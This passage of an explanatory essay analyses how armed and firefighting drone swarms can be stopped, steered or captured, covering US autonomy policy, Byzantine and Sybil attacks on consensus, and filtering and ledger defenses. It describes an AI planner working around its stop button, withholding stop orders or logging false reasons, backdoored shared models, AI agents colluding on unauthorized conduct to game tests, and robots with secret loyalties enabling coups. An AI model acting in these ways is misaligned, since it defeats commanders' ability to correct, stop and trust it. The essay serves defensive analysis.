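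Many drones stop learning before launch. The bias can still enter during training or when engineers retrain the policy on flight logs, but they can remove interrupted stretches from those logs. Neither result covers a planner that already has a model of the stop button and calculates that a stop would lower its score. Such a planner could work around the button without having learned from past interruptions, which is a reason to keep the stop channel out of its reach.

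### What US policy requires

The main US policy on stopping armed drones is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued by the Department of Defense. According to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), it was the first major update since a working group led by Scharre drafted the original in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the update did not radically change the policy.

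The 2023 wording may no longer be in force, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to June 5, 2026, which put the deadline at September 3. On July 24, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still arguing for an update to the definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

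Under the 2023 text, an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The clause therefore works much like a permission to attack that expires. Suppose a commander sends ten armed drones to attack vehicles within a set area for 15 minutes. If three vehicles remain when the time is up, the drones must break off or ask for a new order, and if jamming blocks the request, they must break off.

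But this clause applies when the weapon reaches its limits, so it doesn't cover a commander who changes their mind after five minutes. Other provisions partly cover that case. Trained operators must have clear procedures to deactivate the system's functions, and the department must be able to "disengage or deactivate" AI systems that show unintended behavior. The directive sets no time limit for a stop and doesn't require a channel that bypasses the planner. A centrally controlled group whose stop button works only through the planner's software could therefore satisfy the wording, if the reviewers accepted that as adequate.

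The directive also doesn't require every autonomous weapon to have an operator who can step in during an attack. It defines a category of operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles are exempt from the review.

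The directive has no separate rule for a drone that loses contact. Jamming, false signals and degraded communications count as possible causes of failure, and designers have to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures to acceptable levels. They must also protect the drones against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the harm an unauthorized party could cause, which would cover forged orders. Testing must include analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior. The directive does not cover unarmed drones, even a surveillance swarm that uses the same software as an armed one.

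In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyze the risks of changing these rules. He warned that foreign adversaries might cause incidents by manipulating systems the military had fielded hastily. They would have a motive if an accident could lead an ally to withdraw basing or overflight rights.

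## How a few drones can steer an emergent swarm

An attacker who takes over a central planner controls every drone that obeys it. In an emergent swarm, under some local rules, an attacker who takes over one drone can steer all the rest, because they react to it. Scharre argued that an enemy could hijack some members of a swarm with no central controller but could not cripple or hijack it "in toto". That is true of direct orders, since the other drones don't take orders from the hijacked one, but it isn't true of steering under those rules.

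### One drone that never changes its value

Suppose five drones use the averaging update to agree on how many kilometers east of a road to search. At each step, every drone is supposed to replace its number with the average of all five. Four start at 0, where the fire is. An attacker has taken over the fifth, which broadcasts 10 at every step instead of averaging.

After one step, the four honest drones are at 2, the average of four 0s and one 10. Over the next three steps they move to 3.6, 4.88 and 5.9. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after 21 steps they are within 100 meters of the position the attacker chose. If the fifth drone had started at 10 but followed the rule, all five would have agreed on 2 at the first step.

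For a group of n drones with one that never moves, the formula is:

gap after t steps = starting gap × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 drones, each step closes only 1 percent of the remaining gap. At ten steps a second, half the gap is gone after about 69 steps (7 seconds) and 99 percent after about 459 steps (46 seconds). Adding honest drones slows the attacker down but doesn't change where the group ends up.

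Researchers call a drone like this stubborn. It is one kind of Byzantine drone, a group member that sends false information or breaks the rules, whether through a fault or on purpose. Crashed software that keeps sending an old number would have the same effect as an attack. An operator who steers a flock with a virtual leader also relies on this effect, and the averaging rule works the same way in all three cases.

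LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, simulated a network of 14 members, one of them hostile. Under plain averaging, the hostile member drove the others' values outside their starting range and kept them from agreeing. So one member can disrupt a group as well as steer it. The robot with dead wheels that held its whole swarm in place is a physical example of this disruption and evidence against the claim that nobody can cripple a swarm.

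### How a few informed members lead a flock

Flocking drones react to their neighbors' movements, so a hostile drone may be able to steer them without sending false messages. *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2005) used simulations to measure how many members with a preferred direction are needed to guide a group when the other members cannot tell which ones have it.

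Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed members to travel accurately in the direction those members preferred. Couzin and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 5 percent of the honeybees in a swarm could guide it to a new nest. If drones behaved similarly, five hostile ones might be enough to lead a flock of 100.

However, the leaders can lose their followers. In simulated groups of 50 with five informed members, a stronger preference among the informed members made the group's course more accurate but the group more likely to split. A hostile drone that turns too sharply may therefore fly off alone. Plain averaging over the radio doesn't have this limit as long as the drones stay in range.

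Honest drones that have the correct heading can also counteract the hostile ones. When two informed subgroups had very different preferred directions, the simulated group usually went in the direction of the larger one, even if it had only one more member. In a flock of 100 sent to a fire, six hostile drones could therefore steer the 89 uninformed drones even if the other five were honest and had the fire's location.

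A smaller subgroup can prevail over a larger one if its preference is stronger. In *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011) simulated six members that wanted to reach one target and five that wanted to reach another. When the five had a strong enough preference, the group usually went to their target. Adding members with no preference returned control to the six, because those members tended to join whichever side had more supporters nearby.

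The researchers then tested this with golden shiners, a schooling fish with a natural bias toward yellow. They trained six fish to swim to a blue target and five to a yellow one. With no other fish present, the school usually chose yellow. When the researchers added five or ten untrained fish, the school chose blue more often.

Uninformed drones would therefore protect a flock from a stubborn minority only if a larger number of honest drones prefer another direction. If none of the honest drones has a preference, the uninformed ones have only the hostile drones to follow. Uninformed drones can also help a mistaken majority. If five drones have seen the fire and six are wrongly flying toward fog, the uninformed drones will help the six steer the flock.

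### Stubborn votes

Drones often have to choose between options they cannot average, such as two hillsides. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compares two simple rules for such choices. Under direct switching, a robot copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbor. Under cross-inhibition, which honeybees use when choosing a nest, a robot that receives a conflicting opinion becomes undecided and stops broadcasting. Only undecided robots adopt a neighbor's opinion. Under both rules, robots broadcast for longer if they rate their option highly.

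A rough calculation shows how the rules differ. Suppose 20 of 100 drones always vote for the worse hillside, and honest supporters of the better one broadcast twice as often as everyone else. Under direct switching, about 60 of the 80 honest drones settle on the better hillside and 20 on the worse, so the total count, including the hostile votes, stays at about 60 to 40. Under cross-inhibition, about 67 honest drones support the better hillside, 11 are undecided and only 2 support the worse.

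In the same calculation, raising the number of hostile drones to 31 is enough to bring every honest drone over to the worse hillside under cross-inhibition. With direct switching, 38 honest drones still support the better hillside, and some continue to do so until half the group is hostile. Cross-inhibition gives clearer decisions when there are few stubborn drones, but it can fail suddenly when there are more.

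Zakir and colleagues also ran 24 experiments with 50 small robots on a floor of red and blue tiles. Occasionally, a robot ignored its neighbors and took its opinion from the tile beneath it. In the researchers' equations, this has the same effect as stubborn robots or altered messages. Robots using direct switching often deadlocked when there were such influences, while those using cross-inhibition decided faster and with wider agreement across many conditions.

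### Discarding extreme values

A filter can make averaging much safer. The one LeBlanc and colleagues propose is designed for up to F hostile neighbors per drone. At every step, each drone sorts its neighbors' values and discards the F highest of those above its own value and the F lowest of those below it. If fewer than F values are on one side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

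In the five-drone example with F = 1, each honest drone has a value of 0 and receives three 0s and a 10 from the attacker. It discards the 10, averages the 0s and stays at 0. The result would be the same if the attacker broadcast 10,000.

If no drone has more than F hostile neighbors, the filter always keeps honest drones within the range of their own starting values. If those values run from 40 to 46 meters, no attacker can push the honest drones to 80 meters. However, LeBlanc and colleagues point out that the hostile member of their 14-member network could still bring the others to any value between the honest extremes.

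The filter also discards unusual reports that are true. In the earlier power line example, with F = 1, the drones planning to fly at 40 meters would ignore the one that has seen the line and plans to fly at 80. Designers could have drones report such hazards separately, with a photograph, but would then need a way to check the photograph.

Drones also need enough links to reach agreement when they use the filter. Suppose eight drones fly in two squads of four. Each hears the other three in its squad and two in the other squad. One squad starts at 0, the other at 10, and F is 2. Every drone discards both values from the other squad, so neither squad ever changes its value, even with no hostile drones. This network is well connected by the usual measure, because it stays connected after the loss of any four drones.

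LeBlanc and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property, robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group includes a member with r or more neighbors outside that group. The two squads are only 2-robust. If every drone may have up to F hostile neighbors, the filter works in any (2F + 1)-robust network. For F = 1, that means a 3-robust network, in which each drone hears at least three others. Some less robust networks also work, including the two squads, which can withstand one hostile drone that sends every neighbor the same value.

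Checking this property is slow because even 20 drones can form about 1.7 billion pairs of groups. Building a robust network is easier. Five drones that all hear each other form a 3-robust network, and it stays 3-robust if each drone that joins hears at least three existing members. Flying drones keep gaining and losing links, but the network doesn't have to be robust all the time. In one simulation, about half the links failed in nine steps out of ten, and the honest members still reached agreement, but more slowly.

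*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) gives a computer-checked proof that the filter converges. While preparing it, the researchers found imprecise wording in the main theorem and missing steps in the original proof. Engineers who rely on this guarantee should use the checked version.

### How many liars a group can tolerate

A drone can mislead a swarm by sending different messages to different drones. Suppose drone 1 has to send drones 2 and 3 an order to fly north or south. Drone 2 receives "north" from drone 1, but drone 3 reports receiving "south". Either drone 1 sent two different orders or drone 3 is misreporting the one it received. Drone 2 gets the same messages in both cases, so it cannot determine which drone is at fault.

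A fourth drone solves the problem. Drones 2, 3 and 4 tell each other what they received from drone 1, and each follows the majority. If drone 1 is honest and drone 3 lies, drone 2 has two reports of "north" and one of "south". If drone 1 is the liar, the other three are honest and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved the general limit in 1982, using a story about Byzantine generals that gave the problem its name. If messages carry no signatures, n drones can be sure of agreeing despite f Byzantine ones only if:

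n ≥ 3f + 1

Four drones can therefore tolerate one liar, 20 can tolerate six and 100 can tolerate 33. The same limit follows from the results of LeBlanc and colleagues when every drone hears every other. The n − F honest drones must form an (F + 1)-robust network among themselves, which requires at least 2F + 1 of them.

If every message is a radio broadcast that all the other drones receive, a liar cannot tell different drones different things. In a fully linked group that uses filtered averaging, 2F + 1 drones are then enough to tolerate F liars. For example, five drones could tolerate two liars. If the three honest drones were at 0 and both liars broadcast 10, each honest drone would receive two 0s and two 10s and discard both 10s.

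Digital signatures would also stop drone 3 from forging an order from drone 1, but a hijacked drone can still sign its own false reports.

All these limits assume that the drones know how many members the group has. In a Sybil attack, an attacker makes one drone pose as many, for example 50, and so gains enough votes to defeat any of the limits. A list of approved keys, loaded before launch, prevents this but also keeps out honest drones that arrive later.

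### Making false reports expensive

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tried to remove the influence of robots that sent false reports by making them pay for rejected reports. Up to 24 small wheeled robots moved around a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25 percent. They could communicate only within 10 centimeters of each other.

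Each robot kept a copy of a blockchain, a shared ledger that uses linked codes to expose changes to old entries. A program stored on the ledger, called a smart contract, collected the reports and managed the tokens:

1. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
2. When the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it discards those too far from the group's current average and updates the average with the rest.
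3. Robots whose estimates it accepts get their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens that rejected robots lost.

If the contract rejects 3 of 16 estimates, for example, the other 13 robots share 120 tokens, or about 9 each. Every robot also receives a small basic income, at longer and longer intervals. Robots that keep sending bad estimates soon run out of tokens and can rarely report.

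In the main test, up to 9 of the 24 robots always reported 0 percent white, but the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of 15 honest reports and 9 zeros would be about 9.4 points too low. In simulation, the method also worked against robots that randomly reported either 0 or 100 percent and robots that reported any random number. With 120 simulated robots, a quarter of them bad, the median error stayed below 3 points. The group took longer to reach a result when more of its robots were bad.

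It is unclear how far an estimate could be from the average before the contract rejected it. Strobel and colleagues give the limit as 20 percentage points, but *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Strobel co-wrote, gives it as 10. The smaller figure fits the results better. With nine liars, the first average would be about 15.6 percent, so a report of 0 would pass a limit of 20 but fail a limit of 10. With ten liars, the average would be about 14.6 percent, and an honest report of 25 would also fail the limit of 10.

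This dependence on the early average is a serious weakness. Zakir and colleagues started with eight robots, half of them bad, then added only honest ones. The bad robots had already pulled the average toward 0, so the contract rejected the newcomers' correct reports and the group never recovered. Even in the original experiments, two honest robots that sent poor estimates early earned far fewer tokens than the others.

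The method also fails if most of the robots are bad, since a majority has to agree on what the ledger contains. If the group splits up, an attacker may need to control only a majority of one part. Bad robots can also avoid rejection by reporting false values close to the accepted range, which slowly shifts the result. Strobel and colleagues expect honest reports to outweigh these false ones in most cases, and suggest having robots commit to their estimates before any robot can read the others'.

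Ledgers are also too slow to help drones avoid each other, though one could hold a shared map of the fire. New blocks were at least 15 seconds apart, and a drone flying at 8 meters per second covers 120 meters in that time. However, investigators would need to recover only one robot to get the whole group's message record.

Counting tiles is also much simpler than most missions. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers had tailored earlier ledger defenses to one task and setting, and proposed a general version that designers could adapt to other missions.

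### Voting out bad members

In the follow-up by Zakir and colleagues, robots can expel each other. The method is meant for open swarms, which robots can join during a mission. About every eight minutes, each robot checks the recent estimates and can propose a vote. If enough robots propose one, those with voting rights submit lists of suspects, and the contract expels any robot that is on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it. A new robot is on probation and cannot vote until it has contributed either one or ten valid estimates.

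The robots again estimated the share of white tiles, but the tiles were clustered, so honest estimates varied more. The "naive" bad robots always reported 0 percent. The "smart" ones reported values close enough to the group's average to get past the older token-based defense while pulling the average down. Both kinds also voted to expel honest robots. The researchers ran ten one-hour simulations of each combination of settings, starting with 12 robots.

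| | Bad robots at the start | Robots that join later | Result with a probation of ten estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 4 of 12 | 3 for each robot expelled, half of them bad on average | About a third of the group still bad when the bad robots were smart, but the group's estimate within 5 points |
| Experiment 2 | None | 2 for each robot expelled, plus others at set times, all bad | Up to 80 percent bad, then below 33 percent after bad robots stopped joining |
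| Experiment 3 | None | As in experiment 2, but half of them bad on average | Group almost doubled, and smart bad robots fell to nearly zero |

In all three experiments, the group expelled a similar or larger share of the bad robots and a smaller share of the honest ones when the probation was longer. The difference was greatest in experiment 2. With a probation of one estimate, bad robots gained votes almost immediately, expelled honest members and at times made up the entire group. The ledger could also stall, because only the original robots could add blocks and the group had expelled many of them.

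The vote therefore gives attackers a new way to capture the group. Without a vote, bad robots can only distort the estimate, but with enough votes they can remove the robots that would correct it. Probation works only if the honest members identify bad newcomers before they qualify to vote. An attacker could have its robots behave well until then, though Zakir and colleagues argue that a voting system can take a robot's whole history into account.

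Some honest robots were also expelled by mistake. The detection method treats three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, but honest robots' estimates also become nearly identical as they approach the right answer, so the method can flag them too. The smart bad robots were harder to tell from honest ones, and more honest robots were expelled when smart bad robots were present.

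The evidence comes from simulation, except for four setups that were each run once with real robots, starting with eight. The simulated groups admitted new robots at a limited rate, mostly to replace expelled ones, which kept an attacker from flooding the vote. An operator would need a way to enforce that limit. The designers set the probation, the voting period and the required majority in advance, and the robots could not change them.

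Neither defense has been shown to work on drones in flight. *Resilient coordination in aerial robot swarms* (Oğuz, 2025) presents a method for aerial swarms with temporary leaders that tests for faulty information from part of the swarm and reroutes messages around that part. The method addresses intermittent faults. Deliberately false reports could be harder to detect because they can be made to look normal.

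### When Scharre's claim holds

Scharre made the claim about drones that each react to their surroundings in line with a commander's intent, and a drone with its own copy of the goal is harder to lead away. Suppose the honest drones in the first example store the goal of searching at 0, and at each step give it a weight of 10 percent and the group's average 90 percent. The stubborn drone at 10 now pulls four honest drones only to about 6.4, and 99 honest drones only to about 0.8. If the stored goal has a weight of 50 percent, these figures fall to about 1.7 and 0.1.

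For drones like these, the claim that a larger group is safer is close to correct. However, they respond as weakly to an honest drone that has found the fire somewhere else as they do to one the attacker controls. They also have to get the goal from a source the attacker cannot change, such as a signed mission file.

The claim also holds fairly well for rules that only keep drones apart. A hostile drone has to fly close to its neighbors to force them aside, and drones farther away are little affected. It could still cause a crash or block a narrow gap, but it could not control where the whole group goes.

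Filtered averaging protects a swarm only if each drone has enough links and no more than the assumed number of hostile neighbors. Even then, an attacker may still choose among values within the honest drones' range. Votes and ledgers protect a group only while honest members keep enough of the voting power.

A few hostile drones can steer a swarm that uses plain averaging, or a flock in which most drones have no goal of their own and follow their neighbors. They can do so faster if drones trust a neighbor's report that its turn is deliberate, as in the method Balázs and colleagues tested. Even rules that resist a few hostile drones offer no protection if an attacker can change the software that every drone runs.

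## How one misaligned planner or shared model could control the whole group

A central planner can redirect twenty drones or twenty thousand with its next upload, because each drone flies whatever trajectory it receives. A hijacked drone in an emergent swarm has to get its neighbors to follow it, and some flocks will leave it behind.

Each drone also has little basis for refusing an order, because it sees only its own part of the plan. Suppose someone wants to use the fire service's fleet to follow a journalist. The planner sends drone 3 to photograph a bus stop, drone 8 a café and drone 12 a parking lot. No single order looks suspicious, and only the planner has the full list. Twenty human pilots might talk to each other and question why a wildfire crew needs these pictures.

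### Outsiders, insiders and the planner itself

An outsider has to break in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a software flaw, but may not need to send any orders. If the intruder marks the wooded valley as already searched in the common picture, a planner that works perfectly will keep the drones away from it. Systems that hold this picture are obvious targets in a war. Ukraine's Delta platform combines data from drones, satellites and cameras. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, Kyiv accused Russian hackers in 2022 of targeting Delta with malware meant to steal information. Ukrainian officials said they stopped that campaign while the hackers were still preparing it, but attacks on Delta continued.

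An insider already has access. An operator could move the search area, an administrator could change what the planner minimizes, and a senior officer could order either change. Investigators can identify the person responsible if the system logs what each user does and someone outside that person's chain of command reads the log.

The third possibility requires neither a break-in nor a disloyal person on the mission. An AI planner's goals can differ from its commanders' because they gave it a poor objective, its training rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted, or a developer hid a goal in it. The planner that prefers grassland is a mild example. Such a planner captures the group once it can keep the commanders from overruling it, for instance by withholding a stop order or logging false reasons for its choices.

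Authentication doesn't detect a misaligned planner. An outsider has to steal the key that signs orders, and defenders may detect the theft. The planner is authorized to use the key, so its harmful orders arrive with a valid signature, the right mission number and the next counter value. Replacing the key doesn't help, since the new one goes to the same planner. An independent stop channel would still work, but only after somebody noticed that the orders were wrong.

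An orchestrator for a mixed fleet is an especially valuable target, because an attacker gains more by capturing a planner that directs more kinds of vehicle. However, the Defense Innovation Unit expects to make several awards in its contest. If different fleets use different winners, capturing one orchestrator would not give an attacker control of every fleet.

### The hidden center of an emergent swarm

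An emergent swarm has no planner to seize, but its drones usually run the same software. Vásárhelyi describes the members of a decentralized swarm as interchangeable units. If they all carry the same model, anyone who controls what goes into that model can control the group.

Suppose the shared camera model mistakes low sun on a lake for flames. At six in the evening, all twenty drones turn toward the lake within seconds of each other, each relying on its own camera. This flaw is an accident, but an attacker could plant one. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it detects a trigger, such as a tarpaulin with a certain pattern, and then does what the attacker wants. The attacker needs no password or key during the flight, and the drones' messages can look normal. A shared goal can also misdirect the group without a trigger. If training taught the policy to prefer open ground, all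 twenty copies will neglect the valley without coordinating.

On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, China, some of them on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). That could mean a fault in a central server or in software that every car ran.

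The cause was clearer in San Francisco, where a power outage knocked out traffic signals in December 2025 and robotaxis from Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 blocked roads and emergency vehicles. Across the city, cars running the same software faced the same unusual conditions. Waymo then sent its cars a software update. A company can fix a whole fleet quickly this way, but a bad update could spread just as fast.

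The arithmetic shows how much a shared flaw matters. Suppose ten drones run ten different policies, each of which fails on 1 percent of missions. If the failures are independent:

chance that all ten fail together = 0.01^10 = 10^−20

If the ten drones instead run copies of one policy with a flaw that appears on 1 percent of missions, all ten can fail together on those missions.

No real group would have a joint failure chance as low as 10^−20, because even very different drones share the same weather and satellite signals. If a dust storm disables all ten drones on one mission in a thousand, the chance of joint failure is at least 10^−3.

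Shared flaws also defeat the filters that protect a swarm from a few Byzantine drones. Twenty drones that exchange unsigned messages can tolerate six bad members. If each drone fails independently 1 percent of the time, seven or more will fail together on fewer than one mission in a billion. If all twenty share a flaw, they can all fail together on one mission in a hundred. If only nineteen share it and wrongly report a fire at the lake, the filter may discard the one correct report, which places the fire in the valley, as an outlier.

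A newer defense works even when most of the group is hostile. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) had robots judge each communication link by physical evidence, such as properties of the radio signal, instead of comparing what the messages said. Robots accepted a link only once they had enough evidence that it was genuine. In 35 trials, five honest robots tried to agree on a heading while three hostile ones posed as nine. The honest robots accepted no hostile messages. With an earlier method, they accepted about 70 per trial, which pulled them off course every time.

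Kaminsky and colleagues' method needs only a detector that does better than guessing, but neither of the detectors they used would expose a bad policy shared by the drones. A drone running that policy sends its own messages over its own radio, so the signal looks genuine. If the detector is part of the shared software, a backdoor in that software could also disable it.

Copies of a capable model might even coordinate deliberately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, is evidence that AI agents working as peers can cooperate on conduct nobody authorized. This evidence applies only partly to drones. The agents were general-purpose models that could exchange detailed messages for days. Their most common reason for joining in was to learn how a test would score them, according to Greenblatt (2026), one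 of the investigators. A small flocking policy that broadcasts only positions and velocities is far less able to plan and has no test to cheat on. The comparison would be closer for drones that each carried a language model and could send each other free text.

### Training, updates and mission files

Training is the earliest stage at which one person can change every drone, because an engineer who alters the reward formula, the simulated missions or the training images alters every copy of the resulting policy. Before takeoff, the fire service can calculate a short code from the policy file on each drone and compare it with the code of the approved version. This check detects a drone with the wrong file, but it misses a flaw in the approved file because all twenty drones would still have the correct code.

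Attackers can also get in after training, through software updates. In July 2025, hackers broke into servers that distributed "1001", software that Russian volunteers had written to adapt Chinese-made DJI drones for the war in Ukraine. Service centers installed it from special laptops that received new versions from those servers. The hackers displayed false messages on the laptops and shut the servers down. The developers claimed to have converted about 200,000 drones by March 2025, a figure that outsiders cannot verify.

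The hackers did not seize any drones. Shakirov writes in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that the developers checked the software installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. They told the service centers to stop using the laptops, which paused conversions that had been running at roughly 500 to 560 a day. At that rate, a backdoor that went unnoticed for a week would have reached between 3,500 and 3,900 drones.

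An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on one drone first, then on five, and on the rest after a few days. This would probably expose an ordinary fault, but a backdoor that waits for a trigger could pass every stage. If the update fixes a security flaw, the delay also leaves most of the fleet exposed to that flaw for longer.

When robots exchange learned models in flight, any radio link between them can be used to change those models. In another experiment by Kaminsky and colleagues, three robots built a shared map by sending each other neural networks trained on what their cameras recorded. An attacker replaced most of one robot's messages with a network trained on an altered scene. The finished map contained an obstacle that didn't exist and hid a real hazard. The robots could not easily have detected the fake network by inspecting it, because a network is a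 long list of numbers with no readable meaning. Checking the links kept the attacker's network out, and the resulting map differed by only about 2 centimeters from one made without an attack.

The mission file is the smallest of these openings, since it may contain only a goal and a boundary. Storing the goal on every drone protects a swarm from a stubborn member, but if most of the stored goals are wrong, it also makes it harder for a correct drone to pull the others back. Suppose each of five drones gives its stored goal a weight of 50 percent, and an attacker changes that goal on four of them from 0 kilometers east of the road to 10. The fifth still has the correct goal and keeps broadcasting 0, but it pulls the others back only to about 8.3 kilometers. A signature on the file stops outsiders from changing it, but the person who signs it can still do so.

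### When software replaces people who could refuse

Coups have failed because soldiers would not carry them out. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Someone seizing power has always needed many people to carry weapons, run offices and keep order, and any of them might refuse, stall or warn others. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do this work, a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

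A head of state could openly replace officers with AI systems that obey only the head of state. A developer might also build military robots with secret loyalties that pass every security test and turn against the government after the army deploys them. In a third scenario, a few officials or company leaders have sole access to AI that is far better than people at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and they use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

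Suppose 1,000 drone pilots receive an unlawful order, and each has a 1 percent chance of warning somebody outside. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If one operator with the same 1 percent chance directs all 1,000 drones through an orchestrator, the chance of no warning is 99 percent. Pilots share commanders, news sources and fears, so their decisions aren't independent, and the first figure exaggerates the protection they give. But even a few dozen people who might refuse are a much greater obstacle than one.

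Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the Pentagon's planned drone command to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". An office that only buys software can refuse a system whose controls it distrusts, and a merged command might lose that check. But Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, and the Pentagon plans to ask Congress for the legislation the command needs, both of which would keep more people involved.

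Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to write and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, test models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

There is good reason to doubt that a drone fleet alone could take over a government today, because people still charge batteries, load weapons and repair aircraft, and they could refuse too. This objection is weaker against the full argument, which concerns AI that is better than people at most kinds of work, including much of that support work.

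The safeguards also conflict with each other and with other aims. Software designed to refuse unlawful orders could misjudge a lawful one and refuse it. A commander may find it hard to tell whether a planner is refusing on principle or because it is misaligned. Designers could reduce the danger by letting the software decline an order and report it, but never act against the commander on its own. Sharing powerful systems more widely prevents a monopoly but gives more people the means to misuse them. Tests may miss a secret loyalty, just as replays may miss deception, because the planner may behave well only during tests.

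The discussion beneath *AI-enabled coups* includes a disagreement about how the danger from people using AI to seize power relates to the danger from AI itself. If an AI seized a country and handed power to the person who gave the order, it would have obeyed, which might suggest that alignment was working. One commenter replies that anyone who attempted this would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to keep the power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and could hardly use people to control it at the same time. If so, keeping many people involved protects against both human plotters and misaligned AI.

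### Approval by several people

The simplest way to divide authority over a planner is to require more than one person's approval. For example, the drones could reject any change to the goal, the boundary or the permission to attack unless two of three named officers had signed it. The drones have to check the signatures themselves, because a captured planner could skip a check in its own software.

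Requiring several officers to sign each order makes the group harder to capture but also harder to command. If each officer is reachable 95 percent of the time, an order that two officers must both sign can go out about 90 percent of the time. Requiring signatures from any two of three officers raises this to 99 percent. But if each officer has an independent 1 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that two disloyal officers could capture the group is about 1 in 3,400 under the two-of-three rule, compared with 1 in 10,000 when there are only two officers and both must sign.

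People are also too slow to approve everything. If the planner revises its routes every ten seconds and each officer takes twenty seconds to read a plan, the officers can't keep up. They have to approve the goal and limits and leave the routes to the planner, which gives it enough freedom to neglect a valley. Their approval is a weak check if both officers rely on the planner's summary, so one of them should have another source, such as live video from the drones.

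After the 2024 drone show accident in Orlando, the operator proposed a second check of this kind. According to the NTSB, the chief pilot or a second in command would have to verify every step before a show. The operator also asked for more time on site to reduce the pressure on crews. Without that time, the second person might approve the launch as hastily as the first.

### Different models on different drones

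Buying a fleet's policies from several suppliers limits how many drones a single backdoor can affect. A fleet of twenty drones can tolerate six bad members, so no supplier should equip more than six. Four suppliers are enough, since each can equip five drones, but with three, at least one would have to equip seven or more.

Buyers tend not to choose different policies from one another on their own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a scoring rule can look best to each person who adopts it and still leave everyone worse off, because they all make the same mistakes. If every fire service buys the policy with the best test results, they will all share its weaknesses.

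Four suppliers may also deliver models that resemble each other, especially if they started from the same base model or used the same data. Statisticians can express the resemblance as an effective number of independent models:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of models and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two. ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same errors.

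| Correlation ρ | 10 models count as | 100 models count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how correlated small language models were when they bet on which of two answers was true. Ten copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.7, so they counted as only 1.4 independent forecasters. Their joint answer was right 68 percent of the time, no better than a single copy's 70 percent. The correlation between models from four different families was 0.4, so ten models still counted as only 2.2 independent forecasters. The questions targeted popular misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on other tasks.

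Larger commercial models may be no more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions and finds error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how similar the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. For example, two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

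*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such measurement depends on what one would expect from independent models. Suppose two unrelated camera models each miss 1 percent of fires in clear air and 50 percent in smoke, and half of all flights meet smoke. Each model then misses about a quarter of fires overall. If their errors were independent, both would miss the fire on 6.5 percent of flights. They actually both miss it on 12.5 percent, because smoke makes the task hard for both. Adding a third camera model would not solve this problem, although a thermal camera might.

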